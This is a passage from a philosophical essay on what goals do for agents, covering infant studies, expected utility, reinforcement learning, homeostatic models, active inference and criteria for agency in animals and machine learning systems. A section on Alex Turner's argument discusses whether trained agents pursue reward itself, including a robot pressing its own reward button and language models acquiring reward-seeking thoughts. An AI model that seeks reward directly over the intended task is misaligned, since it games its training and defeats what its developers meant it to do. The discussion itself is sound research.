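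Van Rooij and colleagues support their point with an experiment that Gergely, Bekkering and Király published in 2002. Infants aged 14 months watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her using both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own foreheads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her hands occupied. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants consider why someone chose an action, and infer that a woman with free hands must have had a reason to use her head.

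Later studies make that conclusion doubtful. Markus Paulus and colleagues, again including Bekkering, proposed in 2011 that infants copy what they can match with their own movements. A woman with free hands rests them on the table as she leans forward, and infants need to do the same to keep their balance. The results from five versions of the task fitted this explanation better than the idea that infants judge efficiency. In 2012, Miriam Beisert and colleagues changed how noticeable the surroundings were and found the opposite of the original pattern. They suggested that the blanket had distracted the infants.

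The head-touch study is therefore weak evidence that infants reason about goals, and Paulus et al. offer an explanation close to Hurley's mirroring. But the argument about context doesn't depend on that study, since adults interpret the colleague with the pen by looking at what else is going on.

Experiments that measure how long infants look at an event don't depend on what the infants can physically imitate. In 1995, Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. After the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it took a new, straight path, which suggests that the jump surprised them. They seem to have expected the goal to stay the same and the movement to change. A control theorist would look for the same pattern, because a controlled result stays constant while the actions that produce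 it vary.

Shari Liu and colleagues (2017) asked whether infants can also infer how much a goal is worth to someone. Ten-month-olds watched an animated character reach two targets equally often, but it was willing to make more effort for one than for the other. When the character later chose between the targets, infants looked longer if it chose the one for which it had made less effort. The result held whether the effort depended on the height of a barrier, the width of a gap or the steepness of a slope.

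Suppose that clearing a low, medium or high barrier takes 1, 2 or 3 units of effort. If a character clears the low barrier for one target but refuses the medium one, that target is worth between 1 and 2 units of effort to it. If it clears the medium barrier for the other target but refuses the high one, that target is worth between 2 and 3. An observer who recorded only which targets the character pursued would have no reason to expect it to prefer one to the other.

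The infants may merely have associated one target with more energetic movement, though the three kinds of obstacle make a simple association with height or distance less likely. Mirroring is not a promising explanation, since ten-month-olds can't jump. A single control loop would not explain the character's refusals either, because it would respond to a larger obstacle by pushing harder. An agent that turns back is weighing the target against the effort of reaching it.

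## Decision theory, reinforcement learning and active inference: what does each job

Economists, computer scientists and neuroscientists have exact theories of how agents make trade-offs. These researchers don't sort the quantities in their equations into those that control, evaluate and motivate, but the equations are precise enough for someone else to do so.

### Utility and the rule of maximising

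Decision theory gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a)·u(o)

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

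Suppose the woman can go to her friend's house by bus or by train. The bus is certain to arrive at half past eight, which has a utility of 6. The train would arrive at eight, which has a utility of 10, but it has a 0.3 chance of not running, in which case she will spend the evening at home, with a utility of 0. The bus has an expected utility of 6 and the train 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she takes the train.

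Utility is used here to evaluate the options only by ranking them. If we add 100 to all three utilities, the bus gets 106 and the train 107, and she still takes the train. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, showed that consistent preferences don't determine the scale's zero or unit. A utility of 6 therefore means only that the evening is better than one with a utility of 5, not that it is good. By contrast, a score of −13 for an evening alone in a cold room means that the evening is bad, because zero on that scale is an evening with nothing wrong.

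The formula contains no comparator. The woman doesn't subtract her present state from a target, and her present state matters only because it affects what her actions would lead to. An agent with a utility of −|x − 21|, where x is the temperature, would try to keep a room at 21 degrees by predicting the effect of every setting and picking the best, which a heater doesn't do. If someone had opened a window without the agent's knowledge, it would pick the wrong setting, and it could correct the mistake only by observing the room and choosing again.

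The ranking alone doesn't make the woman do anything. Motivation comes from the rule of maximising, and researchers disagree about what that rule describes. Many economists treat utilities as a summary of choices. On that reading, the train has the higher expected utility *because* she would choose it, so utility can't explain why she takes it. Psychologists more often treat utilities and probabilities as states that produce the choice. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) compares utilities to desires and probabilities to beliefs. If that is right, the utility of an anticipated evening can give her a reason to go, much as it does in the expectancy-value rule.

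### Reward, value and policy

Expected utility theory takes utilities and probabilities as given. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning what to do from experience. Researchers use it to build artificial agents and to model animals. After each action, the agent receives a number called a reward. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

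De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the learning of values with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. Let r be the reward, V(now) the value the mouse has learned for the sound, and V(next) the value of what follows. The mouse learns from the difference between what it expected and what it found:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

If the cheese has a reward of 1, nothing of value follows it, and the mouse has never heard the sound before, then δ is 1. If the mouse adds half of δ to the value of the sound each time, that value rises to 0.5, then to 0.75, and keeps getting closer to 1 while δ shrinks towards zero.

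This process contains a comparator and an error, but it is not control, because the mouse removes the error by changing its own expectation, whereas a heater removes its error by warming the room. The mouse would lower its expectation just as readily if the cheese stopped coming. The error corrects a prediction, which in Michael Smith's terms has the direction of fit of a belief.

Behaviour depends on the policy, which need not contain a target-state. A simple policy lists situations and the actions to take in them, like Castelfranchi's anticipatory classifiers without the expectation. More sophisticated agents use a model of the world to work out where each sequence of actions would lead. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences to consider. O'Reilly and colleagues think it is more practical instead to adopt a goal first and then look for actions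 that lead to it, and that people mostly do so.

Reward supplies the standard, while the learned values evaluate situations and, in agents that choose by comparing values, also motivate. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls the function that assigns rewards the agent's "North Star". In his example, an agent gets reward for cheese but not for grapes. It may choose grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where the cheese is, but if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes through the process that taught it those values, because that process evaluates every change by how much reward it brings. A designer could add a higher-level function that revises the rewards, but something would then have to set that function.

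### Whether an agent seeks its reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent is not, in general, trying to get reward. He was discussing algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world, and in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot may later work out that the button causes its rewards, but it still has no motive to press the button, because thoughts about reward have never helped to produce its behaviour.

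Training that keeps whatever earns the most reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Turner compares this to natural selection, which favoured leaving descendants without producing creatures whose main aim is to leave descendants. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training the robot for reward also trains it to reach red things, and it could end up pursuing either. Some algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to try everything. Rewards that an agent never receives don't train it, just as a person doesn't become addicted to a drug she has never taken, however rewarding it would be.

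If Turner is right, getting reward can be an external function of the robot's behaviour, just as getting protein is an external function of eating. Turner also denied that reward measures how good an outcome is. Similarly, a piano teacher may praise a beginner for a performance that she would criticise in an advanced student, because she uses praise to build skill, not to rank performances.

There are good replies to Turner's claim for some kinds of agent. An agent that plans by calculating which actions would bring the most reward does have reward as its target. A contributor to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the claim fails even for the algorithms Turner had in mind, because a trained system may have learned how to learn. Suppose designers train an agent on thousands of games with different scoring rules, and let it see its score. An agent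 that always chased coins would do badly in most of them. Training would favour an agent that finds out what scores points in the current game and then does it. This is hard to distinguish from seeking reward.

Turner has since narrowed his claim. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood how training on text could give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement could then strengthen those thoughts, but whether it does is an empirical question.

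Sripada's and Turner's arguments are compatible because they are about different agents. Sripada describes an agent that has accurate values and makes no mistakes, so its choices maximise reward by definition. Turner doubts that training usually produces such an agent.

De Font-Reaulx thinks the dispute arises because the theory gives reward two jobs that are done by different things in animals and people. Reward has to be a signal simple enough for evolution to build in, such as the response to sweetness. It also has to be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. If the simple signal is the ultimate aim, then love and science are only ways of triggering it, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it directly. If reward is instead the achievement of sophisticated goals, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how the agent learned those goals when, according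 to the theory, learning already requires an aim.

His solution is to treat a reward signal as evidence of what he calls basic value, just as the pattern of light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. A person who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, even though it would taste the same, because she has learned something about its value from a source other than her reward signal. She could also discount a signal that came from a button, as she discounts an optical illusion once she understands it.

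This separates the signal used for learning from the standard used for evaluation, but it leaves the standard unclear. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He allows that a man could devote his life to holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. This makes it hard to say when a signal is misleading. If a man eats sweets all day, he may be misjudging their basic value, or his mind may represent a different value from that of the reader in the doughnut example, and de Font-Reaulx's definition gives us no way to find out which.

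### Deriving reward from set-points

Biology offers a more definite standard. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, complain that theories of learning tend to go in a circle. The theories hold that animals seek reward, and define reward as what animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin break the circle by calculating reward from the state of the body. Let h be the level of a bodily variable such as glucose, and h* its set-point. The animal's drive, D, depends on how far all its variables are from their set-points:

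D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the deviations grow. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces D:

reward = D before − D after

If n and m are both 1, D is simply the sum of the deviations, which is the evaluation formula without its weights and minus sign. Keramati and Gutkin choose values with n > m > 1. If n is 4, m is 2 and there is only one variable, D is the square of the deviation. For an animal with a set-point of 100, food worth 10 units then has these rewards:

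| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The food is worth a lot to a hungry animal. At 95 it is worth nothing, because eating it would leave the animal as far above its set-point as it was below. At 100, eating it would move the animal further from its set-point.

The formula also predicts that one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose the animal at 80 is also 30 units short of water. Its drive is √(20⁴ + 30⁴), or about 985, and eating lowers it to about 906, so the food that was worth 300 is now worth 79. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The formula also predicts that animals will be cautious. At 80, a certain 10 units of food is worth 300, but an even chance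 of 20 units or nothing is worth 200 on average.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set-points, provided that later rewards count for less. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal at 95 could go straight to its set-point of 100 and earn 25. It could also starve itself down to 50, losing 2,475, and then return to 100, gaining 2,500, for the same total. If each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the detour is worth −2,475 + 2,250 = −225, so the animal should avoid it.

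The theory can explain actions that occur before there is any deviation to correct. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A loop that only corrects present errors couldn't produce this rise, because there is no error when the cue appears.

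Another experiment separates the standard that rewards an action from the state that ends it. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. Yet the same total amount of water satisfied them by either route. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal estimates from taste how much an outcome will reduce its drive and learns from that estimate, while its actual drive depends on what its body absorbs. Saccharin can therefore be rewarding even though it contains no energy.

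In this model, the set-point provides a target, D evaluates the animal's condition, and an expected fall in D motivates the animal. These three quantities differ, but all depend on h*. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends it to eating over long periods.

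The theory is less good at explaining pleasures that don't correct a deficit. To explain why animals overeat rich food, Keramati and Gutkin add to the reward a constant that doesn't depend on drive. With a constant of 150, the animal at 100 would gain 50 by eating another 10 units, and it would stop only at 110. This reproduces the behaviour, but it abandons the idea that all reward comes from set-points. Explaining the woman's delight in the unfamiliar band would require a similar constant, and the theory doesn't explain where such constants come from.

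### Preferences as predictions

Reinforcement learning has separate terms for what an agent expects and what it finds rewarding. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, is an attempt to use expectations alone. It belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. It can do this by revising a prediction or by changing the world to match it. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals it would receive if the arm were already up. Because the arm is down, there is an error, which reflexes remove by lifting the arm. The prediction is thus the target-state of a control loop.

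Critics raised the "dark room problem". If an agent only wants its predictions to come true, it should sit in a dark room, where it can predict everything it will see. One answer is that agents have built-in predictions that they will be fed, warm and safe. After a few hours in the dark room, the agent is hungry, so its prediction of a full stomach is badly wrong. It can't revise that prediction, so it has to go out and eat. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum call this the optimistic version of the theory in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*.

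They distinguish it from a version that Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015, in which the agent compares several policies before acting. It scores each by its expected free energy, and the lower the score, the more likely it is to choose that policy:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Ambiguity is how little the agent's observations would reveal about the state of the world. Searching a cupboard in the dark is more ambiguous than switching on the light first. Risk is the mismatch between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers, with those preferences expressed as probabilities.

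Suppose a man's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to tasting coffee in the next ten minutes and 0.1 to not tasting it. If he goes to the kitchen, he predicts coffee with a probability of 0.8, because the jar may be empty. If he stays in bed, the probability is only 0.05. The usual measure of mismatch takes the logarithm of each predicted probability divided by the preferred one, and averages these using the predicted probabilities:

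kitchen: 0.8·ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

bed: 0.05·ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95·ln(0.95/0.1) ≈ 1.99

If the ambiguity is the same for both, he will probably go to the kitchen.

Preferences of this kind are not quite utilities. A policy that made coffee certain would have a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which is slightly worse than the kitchen's 0.04. The formula favours outcomes that the agent can learn something from, and he would learn nothing from coffee that was bound to arrive. If his preference for coffee were 0.99 instead of 0.9, certain coffee would have the lower risk, at 0.01 compared with 0.43 for the kitchen. An expected utility maximiser who wanted coffee would choose certainty in both cases. Risk measures the distance between a state and a target, although the state is imaginary and the target is a set of probabilities. So this version of active inference has a comparator,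 unlike expected utility theory.

Keramati and Gutkin had already noticed that the two approaches are close. If evolution has made some bodily states much more common than others in a species, an animal far from its set-points is in a state that is improbable for its species. They propose that drive is equivalent to surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability of finding an animal of that species in that state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020), which builds on their theory, also treats choice and learning as ways of minimising surprise.

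### The objection that this erases desire

A bride may expect rain without wanting it, and a theory that contains only predictions has to explain the difference between expecting and wanting. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that predictions alone can't explain what moves an agent to act, or why it does one thing rather than another.

Yon, Heyes and Press base their objection on the opposite directions of fit of beliefs and desires. In predictive processing theories, a mismatch between a prediction and sensory evidence can change either the prediction or the world, depending on the relative *precision*, or weight, that the brain gives to each, so more weight for one means less for the other.

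Suppose a man's hand is 30 centimetres from a mug, and his brain predicts that it is already there, at a distance of 0. If the prediction has 90 per cent of the weight and the evidence 10 per cent, the brain's combined estimate is 3 centimetres. The prediction is strong enough to drive the movement, but he is badly wrong about where his hand is. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 27 centimetres, which is nearly right, but the prediction is revised to fit the evidence instead of moving his hand. Yon and colleagues point out that people can track their hands accurately while reaching, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) discusses the same objection and agrees that it is troubling.

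In 2020, Klein added a problem about learning, which Junker and colleagues describe. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence could easily change this prediction, going thirsty on a long walk would teach the agent that it doesn't drink when thirsty, so the prediction has to resist evidence. But if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need one for every other reason not to drink. An agent whose desires are separate from its beliefs can stop wanting the water without changing its other beliefs.

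Andy Clark, who had helped defend Hurley's model, replied to such worries in *Beyond desire* (2020). He argued that desires emerge as "webs of prior 'beliefs'" and that a single construct serves as both belief and desire. A desire is a prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. These predictions vary in form and in how far ahead they reach, and each one's precision determines how strongly it moves the agent.

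This helps with the mug example, because the man can predict what he would feel if he were holding the mug and separately predict what he will feel now, with his hand still on the table. But these two predictions have different functions. Clark has shown that beliefs and desires could both be predictions, which doesn't rule out a difference between them.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend the related answer that some predictions, which they call "first priors", have priority over others in the brain's hierarchy. Priority might explain why a hungry person acts on the prediction that she will eat and not on the prediction that it will rain. But it seems to do so by ranking predictions by something other than their probability, and such a ranking plays much of the role that desire plays in other theories.

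Junker and colleagues argue that the version of active inference that uses expected free energy already reintroduces desire. Its usual computer models store beliefs about the world in two tables, one for what the agent will observe in each state and one for how its actions change those states, and store preferred outcomes in a third. In one of their examples, an agent that prefers seeing red explores a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. An agent that can do this has both beliefs and desires, even if its designers write both as probabilities.

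The separation lasts only if the agent updates the two in different ways. In 2021 Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed that an agent could learn its preferences from how often it observes each outcome. In their simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to prefer the obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and then eats it every night. This is a serious defect, because people can tell after one mouthful that they dislike a dish.

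The objection therefore succeeds against the optimistic version, at least as a complete theory of action, though Yon and colleagues rightly allow that some levels of the brain might still work that way. The later version avoids the objection by giving up the claim that one kind of belief explains everything.

### One quantity with several jobs

| Theory | What controls | What evaluates | What motivates |
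|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No comparator; repeated choice can correct mistakes | Utility, as a ranking | The difference in expected utility between actions, through the rule of maximising |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy, often without a target-state | Reward and learned value | The learned value of actions, if the agent compares values |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | The learned policy, with the set-point h* as target | Drive, D | An expected fall in D |
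| Active inference, optimistic version | A precise prediction | The error in that prediction | The same prediction, according to its precision |
| Active inference with expected free energy | Predictions that guide movement, under the chosen policy | Preferred outcomes | A policy's lower expected free energy |

In the optimistic version of active inference, a single prediction serves the control, evaluation and motivation functions. One might conclude that the distinction between them is an artefact of everyday language, and that a better theory would drop it.

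The homeostatic model shows why that doesn't follow. Its set-point also affects all three functions. If h* falls from 100 to 90, an animal at 80 is closer to its set-point, its drive falls from 400 to 100, and the reward for 10 units of food falls from 300 to 100. But other changes affect only one function. If the animal learns that a lever no longer delivers food, it loses its motivation to press the lever, while its set-point and drive stay the same. The functions are different because they depend on different things, even though they share one quantity. A theory would refute the distinction only if it ruled out changing one function without changing the others.

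Belief and desire are harder to combine because they require opposite responses when a prediction doesn't match the evidence. If the room is colder than 21 degrees, a prediction of 21 must be revised if it is the woman's belief, but kept if it is her goal. Control, evaluation and motivation all require the goal to stay at 21, so one representation can do all three jobs, although it can't also be her belief about how warm the room is.

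A single goal may still have parts. O'Reilly and colleagues define a goal as a representation, spread over several brain areas, that links an outcome the agent cares about, the perceptions it can use to track its progress, and plans for achieving the outcome. On their account, the woman has one goal of being warm, but damage to one of the links could leave her caring about the cold without forming any plan to deal with it.

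## Whether every agent needs all three functions

A woman who minds the cold but can't form a plan to deal with it has lost part of what a goal normally does, yet she is still an agent. When Paglieri and Castelfranchi argued that Hurley's model needed evaluation and motivation as well as control, they could have meant any of three claims:

- Every agent has goals that control, evaluate and motivate.
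- Every agent that deliberates has such goals.
- Every adequate theory of agency has to describe all three functions.

A theory of agency might have to describe evaluation even if some agents never evaluate anything, just as a theory of transport has to describe engines even though bicycles don't have them.

The 2008 argument best supports the claim about agents that deliberate. Choosing between ends requires evaluation, and the result must be able to motivate the agent, or it would make no difference to what she does. Control is less directly involved, because she needs it to carry out her choice but not to make it.

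The claim about theories follows if an adequate theory must cover agents that deliberate. But such a theory may not need three separate quantities, because a single set-point can serve all three functions.

The commentary gives less support to the claim that every agent needs all three functions. An agent may need evaluation to set its own targets, but an organism might inherit all its targets. Natural selection could even settle the conflict between feeding and avoiding predators through a fixed rule, such as feeding only in the dark. Whether such an organism is an agent depends on the criteria for agency, which philosophers dispute.

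### Rival criteria for agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard conception of action, on which an action comes from a goal and a belief about how to attain it. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1978 with an argument about spiders, which the course notes *Mind and Reality* set out. A spider that walks across its web is doing something, while a spider that someone drags across the web isn't. Frankfurt held that the same difference exists between a man who walks across a room and a man who is carried. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate, so intention and deliberation can't explain the difference in their case. If the difference is the same for the man, they can't explain it in his case either.

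A defender of the standard conception could reply that the two differences are not the same, because people act in a richer sense than spiders do, but would still have to explain what a spider is doing when it walks.

Frankfurt proposed that an action is behaviour whose course the agent guides. Carter explains that Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when adjustments would compensate for forces that interfere with it. When the light fades, a woman's pupils widen purposively, but she isn't guiding them, so she isn't acting. A driver who coasts downhill, content with his speed and direction, is acting even if he never touches the controls, because he is ready to correct the car if it drifts.

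Guidance requires control, but not evaluation or motivation. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents guidance as an alternative to theories that explain actions by the mental states that cause them. But the example of the pupils shows that control is not sufficient, because the agent has to do the guiding, not just a mechanism inside her. Frankfurt therefore needs a way to distinguish guidance by the agent from guidance by such a mechanism.

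Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way for an observer to predict something's behaviour by working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have and assuming that it will act rationally on them. If such predictions are reliably useful, it has goals, whatever its internal structure. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts this test for the simplest kind of goal. Describing a chess program as trying to capture its opponent's queen can help to predict its moves, but it adds nothing to describe a pocket calculator as trying to get its sums right, because a calculator doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

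Someone who says that the chess program wants the queen expects it to prefer positions where it can capture the queen, to choose moves for that reason, and to change its plan if the queen escapes. The description therefore attributes something like all three functions to the program. But it would still be useful even if an engineer found no separate process for each function.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), argue that an observer's judgement can't make something an agent. They require an agent to maintain itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, to be an active source of what it does, and to regulate its activity by a norm of its own. At this basic level they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because it follows no norm of hers. When a mother cat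 pulls her kitten close on a cold day, the kitten gets the warmth it needs through its mother's action rather than its own.

In their view, the simplest norms come from staying alive. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. This requires control and rudimentary evaluation, but the cell doesn't have to anticipate a result. Their idea of control also differs from an engineer's. They argue that a separate part with a fixed norm couldn't regulate the system, because a norm that ignored the state of the whole system would be an external constraint on it. If so, the brainstem neurons that Yin treats as a built-in target for blood pressure can't be a model for agency.

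An account based on survival doesn't explain why someone learns Latin. The enactive approach explains minds by organisms' activity in their surroundings. In *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, McGann (2007) had already complained that this approach had no definition of a goal that covered social and cultural activities as well as biological maintenance. To supply one, McGann drew on work by Alicia Juarrero and looked for the mechanisms of goal-directedness characteristic of each of Merlin Donald's four stages of cognitive evolution, which run from memory for particular events, through mime and spoken language, to writing. If these mechanisms differ, we have little reason to expect every agent's goals to have the same functions. Barandiaran and his co-authors also allow for norms that come from habits and culture, although their main example is a cell.

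### Removing one function at a time

A thermostat has only the control function. Its behaviour is purposive in Frankfurt's sense because it compensates for draughts, but it is unclear whether any agent guides that behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues would not count it as an agent because it doesn't maintain itself and someone else sets its target. On Dennett's test, saying that it wants a warm room predicts little more than the rule that it turns the heating on below 19 degrees.

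The thermostat does not clearly count as an agent under any of these criteria, but that is poor evidence that agents need evaluation and motivation, because a thermostat that also weighed warmth against the price of fuel would still depend on people to set its target and maintain it.

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are spectators who only evaluate, since they care about the weather but have no disposition to act. They are a better example than a woman watching her team lose on television, who can't affect the match but is an agent because of everything else she does. Frankfurt would find no behaviour for the Weather Watchers to guide, and they would not meet Barandiaran and his colleagues' requirement that an agent be a source of activity. If a Weather Watcher could choose which cloud to watch, and return to it after a distraction, it would be guiding its attention and would no longer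 be a pure spectator.

People with locked-in syndrome can communicate with their eyes but cannot otherwise move. Unlike Weather Watchers, they still have plans that they would carry out if they could. Dung rates agency on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. He says that people with locked-in syndrome lack efficacy but are agents and score highly on the other four dimensions.

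An agent might also evaluate outcomes and plan without being motivated to act. Suppose a man judges that a visit to his sister would be good and works out which bus to take. He would notice if the bus went the wrong way, but the prospect of seeing her never motivates him to go. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would count him as an agent, because it takes the essential property of agents to be their ability to model what would happen if they acted in different ways. Dung would not count him as an agent if he never sought out any state at all, because on Dung's account agency requires at least a minimal degree of goal-directedness.

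The case is hard to describe consistently, however, because planning is itself something people do. If the man set out to find the right bus, something moved him to do so. If the plan just came to him, like a tune stuck in his head, then even his planning is something that happens to him.

Control is the hardest function to remove. Barandiaran and his colleagues discuss someone who dives off a cliff into the sea. During the fall, gravity causes nearly all her motion, and she can't return to the cliff. They still count the dive as an action because her own muscle movements took her from standing on rock to falling. But the dive still involved control, because she guided those movements. If the thought of the water had made her legs jerk and she had been unable to adjust them, she would have had a motive and moved without acting, like Davidson's climber, whose hand loosened because a thought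 unnerved him.

An agent does not need to correct each movement as it happens. A diver who enters the water badly can jump differently next time, which is a slow form of control. If someone could correct nothing, either during an attempt or between attempts, her wishes would still set off movements, but it is hard to see what would make those movements her own.

None of these cases lacks evaluation alone. A closer example is a man who checks his front door for the tenth time. The goal of having the door locked still motivates him and guides his hand to the handle, but finding it locked no longer makes his evening seem any better. He is acting by Frankfurt's criterion, so a person can perform a single action without still using its goal to evaluate how good things are. If nothing seemed better or worse to him, he could continue what he was doing, but he would have no basis for choosing a different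 goal.

### Goals in artificial systems

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) distinguishes having a function from having a goal. A heart, for example, can pump well or badly, but it isn't an agent. Butlin's example of a machine with only a function is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. During training, AlexNet assigned probabilities to 1,000 possible labels for each picture, received the correct label, and adjusted its connections. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

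Butlin contrasts it with a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Suppose a game has two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives no points but leads to treasure worth 10. Suppose also that the program counts points one step later at 90 per cent of their value. Once it has learned what the treasure is worth, it values the right door at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the left door at 1. It comes to choose the right door because of what that choice makes possible later.

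Butlin calls this "sensitivity to instrumental value". He counts something as an agent only if at least some of its outputs come from a learning process that has this sensitivity. His criterion excludes thermostats and a robot whose designer programmed it with an efficient route through a maze.

Suppose an engineer trains a second program to copy the first, by showing it each screen with the first program's choice as the correct answer. The copy also opens the right door every time. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training rewarded it for matching the first program's choices, regardless of where the door led. Dung's test for minimal goal-directedness is based on overt behaviour, so it can't distinguish the two programs if they always behave alike.

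Butlin's criterion has the advantage of explaining why the original program makes its choices. But it also implies, as he accepts, that a perfect replica of an adult human that came together by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent, because it would have no history of learning. This is hard to believe, because the replica could weigh up what to do and then do it.

The two philosophers also disagree about language models. Butlin argues that models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, since their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. Dung thinks that such models, if they are complex enough, have at least minimal goal-directedness, because the best way to predict their behavior is to attribute to them the goal of predicting text accurately. But he also says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and that language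 models without additions lack efficacy because they only produce text.

Developers train some language models further by reinforcement, so Butlin's verdict doesn't apply to all of them. By his criterion, a model could become an agent if its outputs during training affected what it encountered next and the training evaluated whole sequences of outputs.

Butlin and Dung also disagree about reasons. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model to search through the consequences of their actions can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Dung replies that this is only a more demanding kind of goal-directedness. In his view, a reason has to belong to the system as a whole, and he suggests that this may require the ability to reflect on the reason and endorse or reject it. If the motivation function requires reasons in this sense, many animals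 lack it, so either those animals are not agents or not every agent has all three functions. The claim that every agent has all three is more plausible if the motivation function only requires that an anticipated result move the agent to act.

### Three counterexamples

A pianist who has practised a scale for years doesn't aim at each note. She still has control, since she presses a stiff key harder without thinking about it, but she need not find the note good or expect anything that gives her a reason to play it. Devaluation tests also show that some habitual actions persist after their results lose value.

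The defender can answer that the functions belong to the larger action, whose automatic parts need not be intentional, as Castelfranchi holds. *The Guidance Theory of Action* criticises theories based on Frankfurt's idea and argues that Anscombe's approach can account for automatic and habitual actions. Anscombe identified intentional actions by whether a certain kind of "why?" question applies to them. If asked why she played F sharp, the pianist can say that she was playing the scale of G major.

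This is a good answer for the pianist, but it would not work for an animal with *only* habits. Dung thinks that habitual behaviour still shows preferences between states of the world, and that it is unclear how many animals can do more. The defender would have to deny that an animal with only habits is an agent, or give up the claim that every agent needs all three functions.

Bacteria are a harder case because we can't appeal to a larger action. *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising. Suppose it can swim only towards the food or away from it, at 20 micrometres per second, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. After one run in each direction, it has gone 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back, so it is 10 micrometres closer to the food.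 Barandiaran and his colleagues point out that the bacterium has no access to its own position. It can register only a signal that rises and falls.

They still consider it a clear case of an agent, because it is the source of its movements and regulates them in a way that keeps it alive. The rising or falling signal gives it a crude measure of whether things are improving. But it doesn't anticipate a place with more food, so it lacks the motivation function.

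A defender could reply that the bacterium has no goals by Castelfranchi's definition, because nothing in it represents being well fed. Getting food is then an external function of its swimming. Butlin's criterion would also exclude the bacterium if its way of swimming is entirely inherited. But this reply saves the claim about every agent only by restricting the word "agent" to things that represent goals or learn. The bacterium isn't a counterexample to the claim that agents which deliberate need all three functions, since it doesn't choose between ends.

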